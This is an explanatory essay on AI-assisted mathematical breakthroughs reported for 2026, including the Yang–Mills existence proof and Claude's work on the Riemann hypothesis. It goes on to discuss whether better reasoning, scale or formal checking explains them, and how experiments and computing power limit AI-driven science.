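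Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare one paper with one formal proof, as the group did.

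The mismatch matters less for judging whether the theorem is true than for judging what the agents contributed. Mathematicians have to understand a proof to judge whether it contains a new idea, and the version they can most easily read is the one Lean didn't check.

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

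OpenAI's proof also doesn't settle what happens when no outside force acts. On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up in this case too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the result as stronger than OpenAI's. If it is right, statement A is false, and smooth flows can break down without any outside force. But they didn't release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team can fully check the proof yet. The need for such a file suggests that the proof relies partly on numerical computation, as the approach that followed Hou and Luo did. If so, a second human strategy contributed to solving the problem.

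### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. The fields of the nuclear forces act on themselves, whereas beams of light pass through each other almost unaffected. This self-interaction makes the equations much harder to handle, especially when quantum mechanics is included.

A quantum field theory averages over every possible arrangement of a field, including ripples of every size. Taken literally, the average involves infinitely many ripples and gives infinite answers. Physicists avoid this by replacing space and time with a grid of points, on which the average makes sense. They then make the grid finer, adjusting the strength of the force as they go. The predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but this doesn't prove that they converge to a definite theory as the grid spacing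 shrinks to zero. Proving that is the existence half of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem.

The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap. In a quantum theory, empty space has the lowest possible energy. A mass gap means that the next energy level is higher by at least some fixed amount Δ, so the lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. The influence of one point on another then falls off with distance r roughly like e^(−Δr). Physicists are confident that the gap exists, partly because computer simulations show it, but no one has proved it.

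In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed a way to control the grid as it gets finer. He replaced each small block of points with an average, which gives a similar theory on a coarser grid, and repeated this many times. If each step doubles the spacing, ten steps make the grid about a thousand times coarser. The hard part is proving that the errors stay bounded however many steps there are, and so however fine the original grid was. Balaban made substantial progress, but his papers are very complicated and he didn't complete the construction.

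### The 1,147-page proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, building on Balaban's techniques. Its press release, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September, eight days after OpenAI first set its agents to work on the Millennium problems. The Lean version was finished on 16 October. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists approached by OpenAI accepted the result, according to the newspaper Mint. The committee had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the existence problem, but its members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

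The committee described the result more cautiously in its later statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The same day, it released the rest of OpenAI's material, including the written proof, without endorsing it.

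Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that the result solves half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence", which he thinks is what OpenAI has proved. A weak existence proof shows that the ever finer approximations stay within bounds, so some selection of them must approach a limit. It needn't show that every such selection has the same limit, or what properties the limit has. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays within bounds, but its odd-numbered terms have a limit of 1 and its even-numbered terms have a limit of −1. The official description accepts a weak existence proof only if other methods establish important properties of the limit, such as the mass gap.

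The committee didn't answer this objection in its statement of 25 November. But Jaffe is one of its five members, so the committee knows the official conditions well. Witten, who isn't a member, calls the proof a "very important milestone". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit writes that he saw few new ideas in the released material. If he is right, the proof is a stronger example of what labour can do and a weaker example of machine insight.

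### Ten Balabans

Witten thinks Balaban's programme mainly lacked people. He told Mint that it had no obvious "showstoppers" but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He believes there is no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

Hindsight may have influenced the first judgement, since he made it after seeing that the proof was possible. But he and Jaffe had drawn a similar distinction in the official description of the problem, long before any AI system could attempt it. They wrote of "ample indication" that known methods could construct the theory in a finite space. But they saw no ideas at the time that pointed towards a mass gap that holds however large the space is, and no method for extending the construction to infinite space.

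A second effort fits Witten's view. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports that Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have been using AI to construct Yang–Mills theory and say they have an existence proof in four dimensions. The proof runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages, so it may contain serious errors. If it holds up, two groups will have finished the same construction within months of each other, after people had left it incomplete for over 30 years. That would be easier to explain if the remaining work needed labour than if it needed a rare insight.

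Witten's remark only partly supports the speed-and-copies claim, because he asked for ten Balabans, not ten ordinary physicists, and very few people could do the work at all. Copies of an AI system would have helped only once the system could reason well enough to follow Balaban's methods and extend them. Its developer could then have run thousands of copies, which might have done much of the remaining work, whereas nobody could have trained nine more Balabans in the 1980s.

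If problems without a marked route need better reasoning, as the quality claim holds, then running many more copies of the models that proved existence should not be enough to prove the mass gap. So far this is only a prediction. Nobody has reported a proof, but that is weak support, because OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems in September and soon moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes.

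A proof of the mass gap would be a useful test of the quality claim, but what it showed would depend on how it was found. If the model that proved existence also proved the gap after a hundred times as much work, using an idea that experts agreed was new, that would count heavily against the claim, because more thinking of the same quality would have produced the missing idea. If that model failed even with the larger budget and a better model succeeded with a smaller budget, that would strongly support the claim. A proof that was a long extension of Balaban's methods would show that Witten was wrong about the route, but would be little evidence of whether machines can find new routes.

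To tell these cases apart, mathematicians would need to know which model produced the proof, how much computing it used, what people told it and how earlier attempts failed. Experts could also help by writing down now which approaches to the mass gap they consider promising, because a proof's central idea may look obvious once the proof exists.

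## The Riemann hypothesis and other conjectures thought to need new ideas

In March 2026, before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone has to connect two areas nobody had linked. According to Understanding AI, Tao also guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. An AI system contributed to it, so if Tao was right about what the problem needed, the system helped to create new mathematics or to connect two areas.

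### What the hypothesis states

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which he extended to complex numbers. These have a real part and an imaginary part, so each one corresponds to a point on a plane. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Apart from some that are easy to describe, all of these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly ½, which would put them all on one vertical line, the critical line. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but that leaves infinitely many.

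The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 primes below a million, while a formula of Gauss's predicts about 78,627. The error is 129. Roughly speaking, a zero with real part β adds a wave of height x^β to the error for primes up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to 10²⁴ is at most about 10¹² times a modest factor. A single zero with real part ⅞ could make it about 10²¹.

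### Sixty agents in August

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 others for about a day and a half.

They proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line, but they didn't prove the hypothesis. The previous record was 41.6 per cent. Brian Conrey had passed 40 per cent in 1989, so three decades of work by specialists had added less than two percentage points.

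Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the coordinator's 60 launches by what they turned out to be for.

| Purpose | Agents |
|---|---|
| Supplied a core idea of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Useful to the paper, but not to the main proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking and refereeing | 13 |
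| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

Each agent got a written brief and could see only the files named in it. Most research briefs required the agent to test its argument on a control, a function that resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. An argument that worked equally well for the control had to be wrong.

The early attempts came from very different parts of mathematics, but by the coordinator's account they all met the same obstacle. Their first substantial step required either Weil positivity, a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, or something just as strong. When Sumner took this convergence as a sign of progress, the coordinator corrected him, saying it was only a rediscovery of what experts already believed.

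One of these failures led to the eventual result. André Weil had found a table of numbers that mathematicians can calculate from either the primes or the zeros. Such a table has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Zeros off the critical line come in pairs, and each pair can contribute one positive and one negative eigenvalue, while a zero on the line can contribute only a positive one. An agent had found many negative values in a related construction, which ruined its plan. Twelve hours later, the coordinator proposed counting the negative eigenvalues to set an upper limit on how many zeros could be off the line, and gave the job to an agent called E2.

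Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces E2's record. Within 50 minutes, E2 concluded that the plan was useless. The correct table had no negative eigenvalues in any range E2 could compute, and a low count wouldn't have helped anyway, since pairs off the line can exist without showing up in a finite table. About an hour and a half later, E2 wrote a proof that counted the positive eigenvalues instead.

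Suppose a stretch of the strip contains 100 zeros, with a of them on the line and b pairs off it, so that a + 2b = 100. The table can then have at most a + b positive eigenvalues. A calculation from the primes shows that it has at least about 75. Therefore

a = 2(a + b) − (a + 2b) ≥ 2 × 75 − 100 = 50,

and at least half of the zeros lie on the line.

The coordinator first responded, "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent three agents to look for errors without seeing each other's reports, and they found one repairable gap. Sumner then typed an instruction to push the result to two thirds. The coordinator recommended using more detailed statistics of the primes, which turned out to be impossible. A second agent ignored that advice and adapted the inequality m² ≥ 2m − 1, from a 1973 argument by Hugh Montgomery, to the eigenvalues. It got two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised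 this to 67.2 per cent.

Both times, the coordinator chose a fruitful object to study but was wrong about how to use it, and the agent it briefed found the step that worked. These are Claude's own accounts, and the logs leave out its private reasoning, so they are better evidence of what the agents tried than of why. The theorem has stronger support, because Conrey and Dan Goldston, both experts on these zeros, examined the paper, and Claude produced a Lean proof with help from another Anthropic employee.

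It is unclear whether this was an insight or only work that nobody had got round to. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derives the same bound from a paper by Enrico Bombieri and another by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years earlier. That fits Tao's second possibility, a missing connection, though these papers are about the same function rather than distant fields. Experts had not overlooked the subject. Goldston and a colleague had listed a closely related question as an open problem and had helped to prove the main theorem about primes that Claude's argument uses. Ye already knew that the bound was provable, which makes it much easier to see which papers to combine.

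### The November proof

Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later Alpöge, one of Anthropic's mathematicians, had a proof by a different method. He worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

Alpöge writes in his four-page note that he chose the approach. He had in mind two ideas from a simpler setting, where mathematicians had long known that a version of the hypothesis is true. He looked for the corresponding situation in the whole numbers. One source of these ideas was an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969.

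Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed prime. He constructed a polynomial that is zero to a high multiplicity at every solution, meaning that its first several derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree 1,200 can have at most 1,200 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 120 solutions. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

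This can't be copied directly because whole numbers can't be differentiated, so multiplicity has no obvious meaning for them. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. Each lift takes the place of one more unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

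He calls it one of dozens of such moments, and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He has little mastery of some of the mathematics, especially the theory of symmetrical functions on larger groups. He also gives some credit to OpenAI. He had recognised one of its published arguments as Stepanov's without the multiplicity, but saw only later what this made possible.

The human contribution was therefore greater than in August, when Sumner mostly sent encouragement. An expert picked the starting point and kept looking for a particular kind of object by analogy. Claude supplied a large part of the technical argument and made at least one decision that Alpöge found astonishing. This account of who did what rests mainly on Alpöge's memory, and he took parts of the timeline from a summary by Claude that he warns may make no sense. He also works for the company whose model he is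 praising, and it went public the day before his announcement.

### What the checkers certified

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library, certified that both the formal statement and the proof are correct. The proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on anyone's account. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the two groups ran several independent checking programs, including two formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. It is therefore very unlikely that the result rests on a bug like the one that let through a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

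Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports his own check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that they don't cover the wider families that mathematicians often call the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

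Specialists have been slower to change their habits. *Simple Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-Function* (Xu, 2026) cites Alpöge's announcement but still states every result as conditional on the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof turned out to be much longer than it needed to be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original, and a more readable one in about 300,000. Rubinstein's checks of the compact version found no errors. Alpöge had claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later said he was joking. The true figure was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thinks most of the material is unnecessary.

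### Whether the proof contains a new idea

Maier writes that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. By then, Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three companies' AI models, had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Lean code guarantees that the theorem is true, so these are gaps in the explanation rather than in the proof.

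Explanations have improved quickly since. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step account, which connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, so proving that it is smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ proves that it is zero. Divisibility and size seem to play the same roles here as multiplicity and degree do in Stepanov's argument.

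On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note on the core of the argument. The note is too short to contain the whole proof, but if other specialists agree that it explains how the proof works, then the proof has a central idea and isn't just a vast collection of cases.

Whether that idea meets Tao's standard depends partly on how the standard is defined. The two areas were already connected, since mathematicians have compared whole numbers with Stepanov's simpler setting for most of a century, but they had no way to carry the proof across. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof, once understood, would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann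 Hypothesis*. On the evidence so far, the proof needed a new connection, as Tao expected, but that connection was made largely from existing tools. Its use on other problems would be a stronger sign of new mathematics. The company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to further zeta functions, but its proof relies on three assumptions from the literature that others still have to check.

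### A rival proof without AI

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a broader version of the hypothesis for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford University. He had expected to spend another year on it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft.

Within about eight hours, readers had reported problems they found in the argument with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* adds that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The draft is therefore a plan with much of the supporting material, but not yet a proof.

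The attempted proof could still become important evidence. If Masullo or others can repair it, one person will have solved the problem independently in a little over a decade. The hypothesis would then have been within reach of human reasoning, even if only a very unusual human's, and the AI system's main advantage would have been speed. If the gaps can't be repaired, that will show little, because most attempts at hard problems fail.

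### The other conjectures of 2026

Exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI reported that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model. TNW counted 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. Some have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Only some came with Lean proofs, and a Lean proof doesn't always cover the result in the manuscript.

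One example is the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine what is inside. One manuscript claimed that they do, up to distortions that leave the surface fixed, for a large class of materials that conduct differently in different directions. OpenAI's published Lean proof on the subject established a different theorem, about cases in which the measurements are not enough. Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, gave a Lean proof of a special case of the manuscript's claim, in which the object is a ball and the measurements cover its whole surface. They fixed the exact statement on 8 October, before their AI tools started the proof, so that the tools couldn't make the task easier by changing it. The general claim has not yet been checked this way.

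Two manuscripts claimed that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 11/12 or, in a stronger version, above ⅞. Mathematicians had never proved any fixed limit below 1. The first result drew on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed earlier, so it was at least partly an extension of known work. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) quotes Dunn as believing the 11/12 manuscript correct, but thinking it too early to know whether it would help with the full hypothesis. Several people then wrote their own Lean proofs of the 11/12 result. Alpöge's theorem made both limits obsolete for the zeta function within seven weeks.

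Another result in the release is harder to describe as an extension. The usual way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, and mathematicians want to know how far they can lower the exponent. Between 1990 and 2024 they reduced it from about 2.376 to 2.371. The October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that a wide class of variations on the main existing method cannot get below about 2.308. A proof of 2.25 must therefore use something from outside that class, and more work within the class could not have produced it. Cârstea and Oksanen report that two mathematicians have independently extended OpenAI's formal proof to other number systems, which suggests that people can already build on it.

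OpenAI and Anthropic have also each released formal results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns puzzles in which n switches must be set on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. A technical report of 3 November, which Cârstea and Oksanen cite, connects the two companies' formal results with a Lean argument that others have checked. Judging by its title, *A verified negation of PositiveRateETH*, the results appear to refute at least one form of the hypothesis. Because the companies wrote their formal statements separately, a proven link between them makes it less likely that either formalized the wrong question. A refutation wouldn't necessarily produce a practical method, because the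 faster methods might only overtake existing ones on puzzles too large for any computer.

### Three explanations

One explanation for these successes is that the problems required much more reasoning, but not better reasoning than humans can do. Ye's paper supports this, since the pieces of the August proof had been in print for 26 years. Both Riemann results also depended on human work, which supports the same explanation, and a repaired version of Masullo's draft would be further evidence for it.

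Claude did surprisingly little thinking in August, however. It produced 31 million tokens across both sessions, including all the failures. By the same rough conversion as for the Navier–Stokes run, that is about two and a half years of one mathematician's thinking. Specialists had spent far longer on the same percentage since 1989. The amount of thinking therefore doesn't explain the August result, unless Anthropic was lucky or had tried many other problems without reporting them. It better explains the Navier–Stokes result, for which the agents produced about 4,000 times as many tokens.

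Models may now reason better than people in mathematics, though the records support this more for some parts of reasoning than for others. E2 took less than an hour to see that its assigned route was empty, and it then found a use for the same object, one that specialists had missed. In November, Claude could work in areas that Alpöge, a professional number theorist, hadn't mastered. But much of that advantage is breadth of knowledge, which a well-chosen group of specialists might match if they communicated well enough. The coordinator's forecasts were often wrong, half of the agents it launched made no progress, and Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when it had to choose its own approach.

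The August failure and the November success are weak evidence that Alpöge's judgement made the difference, because he also had nearly six weeks instead of a few days and may have had a better model.

The remaining possibility is that mathematics is special because people and programs can check proofs. In most subjects, no one could trust a 17-million-line argument that nobody had read, but Lean can verify a proof of that length. Sernau's team could also cut more than 99 per cent of the proof, knowing that Lean would catch any step they broke. Checkable problems also make good training material. If this is the main reason for the models' success, their skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

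Formal checking can't be the whole explanation, because E2 found its proof without Lean. It reasoned informally, then tested its formulas on known zeros and on artificial ones it had placed off the critical line. Those tests took very little effort and gave answers within minutes. The relevant difference between mathematics and other subjects may therefore be how easy it is to discover that an idea is wrong, which also helps human mathematicians.

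Experiments could separate these explanations. To test whether the proof needed more thinking or better thinking, Anthropic could give E2's original brief to the same model many times and count how often it finds the proof, then give the brief to an older, weaker model with a hundred times the budget. As with the mass gap, if the older model succeeded, that would count against the claim that better thinking was needed. Both models' training would have to have ended before August 2026, since later models may have been trained on the proof.

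The same approach would test how much checking matters. Researchers could give one model open mathematical problems with and without the ability to run Lean or numerical tests. If its success rate fell sharply without them, fast feedback would account for much of its apparent skill. They could also ask it to propose explanations for puzzling results in a laboratory science, and compare its proposals with those of experts once the experiments had been done. A model that reasoned better in general should choose better hypotheses there too, even though it would take months to find out which were right.

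## Problems limited by experiments, data and computing power

Most scientists have to wait for laboratory results, unlike the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026. Neither more thinking nor better thinking can supply a missing measurement.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), published on his website The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI, smarter than people, works out in a few hours how to design artificial proteins. It emails its orders to a dozen laboratories and two days later has the parts for advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

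Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the researcher thinks faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he writes. Simulations don't avoid the problem, since someone has to check them against real experiments, which take just as long. Kelly expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask, but he denies that the results would be instant.

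This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, but it is less relevant to the quality claim. In a shorter version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly lists creativity, data and experience among the things besides intelligence that solve problems. But having good ideas is part of reasoning quality, so he and defenders of the quality claim partly agree on this point.

His protein example also needs updating, because AlphaFold now predicts the shape of most proteins far faster than a laboratory can measure it. It learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about five decades. Computation solved much of the problem without new experiments, but it depended on those earlier measurements.

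### The returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests measuring the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI.

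| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own rate |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too few collider results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws on clinical trials, and habits that are slow to change |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

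Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, cutting the starting error to a thousandth adds only about ten useful days, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Reducing the starting error that much requires better instruments rather than better reasoning.

Amodei is more cautious than Kelly about physics. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with today's data, but thinks they might build the next accelerator sooner. More generally, he argues that most of the limits he describes are firm at first but that intelligence finds ways around them over time, though never around physical laws. For example, an AI system might learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or improve how clinical trials work.

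### Ten months of thinking and twenty of experiments

Suppose a project needs 10 months of thinking and 20 months of experiments, one after the other. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and better reasoning cuts the experiments by a factor of *q*, the project takes

10/s + 20/q months.

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |
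| Half the experiments | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

Halving the experiments therefore saves as much time as thinking a hundred times faster.

Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed by making each one more informative. Suppose one of 64 chemicals in a mixture is poisoning a cell culture, and each test takes two weeks. A researcher who tests the chemicals one at a time may need 63 tests, or almost two and a half years. A researcher who tests half of the remaining chemicals together each time needs six tests, or 12 weeks. No reasoner can guarantee an answer in fewer than six, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of remaining chemicals. If knowledge from earlier work narrowed the list to eight chemicals beforehand, three tests would be enough.

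A laboratory with 64 dishes could test every chemical at once and have the answer in two weeks, with no cleverness. Equipment can therefore replace good judgement when the tests don't depend on each other. Copies of an AI system could help to operate that equipment, but they don't provide it.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The AI he has in mind reasons better than Nobel Prize winners, runs at 10 to 100 times human speed and works in millions of copies, so his forecast doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effects of speed and scale.

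He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives most progress in biology. He argues that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many come from small projects that nobody expected much of. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

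The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of the 25 years went into collecting data. In 1987 researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, but they didn't know what the sequences were for. Others worked that out in the 2000s, after laboratories had read enough genomes to show that parts of the sequences matched viruses, and experiments confirmed it in 2007. A better reasoner might have guessed the purpose earlier from the few genomes available, but nobody can say how much earlier.

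Amodei relies more on doing many projects at once than on speeding up each one, since he thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other. He doesn't expect each project to finish ten times sooner, which in the 30-month example would require cutting the experiments from 20 months to less than three. Running ten times as many projects at once, though, would take about ten times as much laboratory work, unless the AI chose experiments much better or made them cheaper. So the forecast depends on both how clever the AI is and how quickly people and robots could build and run laboratories.

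He is very sceptical about getting a hundred years of progress in one year. Experiments unavoidably take time, and researchers need to repeat some of them to learn things that nobody can deduce.

Clinical trials are a case where better ideas shorten the waiting. Amodei points out that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

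n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, whereas one with d = 0.5 needs only 64. Finding a drug that works five times as well therefore makes the trial 25 times smaller. It doesn't remove the wait for slow diseases, though, because a smaller group of patients takes just as long to age.

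### What happened in the laboratory

Amodei's argument is about a future system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models of summer 2025 helped beginners at a laboratory bench. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, in a fully equipped laboratory but without protocols or human guidance.

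The main outcome was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), and chance easily explains the difference. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without them. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

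The trial can't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they got, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

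Both groups of beginners named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any language model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so a shortage of machine thinking was probably not their main problem. In assembling DNA, however, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and the beginners couldn't easily spot these mistakes. Those errors were failures of the models' reasoning or knowledge.

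Hong and colleagues therefore identify both practical skill and beginners' ability to get good answers from a model as limits. Their results don't show how much the same models would have helped trained biologists, and much better models have come out since.

Anthropic's more recent *Claude accelerates protein design* covers an earlier stage of the work. It reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 5 took on routine work in analytical chemistry. These are the company's own results. Anthropic also notes that verifying results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in the fields where AI has advanced fastest, so experimental testing limits progress.

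### AI research and its own experiments

Experiments in AI research are training runs, which don't require waiting for cells to grow. Researchers can do a thousand runs at once if they have enough chips, so their main constraint is computing power, although the largest runs also take months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the staff worked. Researchers were also doing more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

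None of these figures measures progress directly. An agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's. If the two were equal, OpenAI would have had about four times its human research effort, but with a λ of 0.5 in the research production function, that would only have doubled its output. OpenAI's computing power also grew during the period, which could explain some of the extra experiments.

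OpenAI describes two limits, human direction and computing power. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI thinks computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

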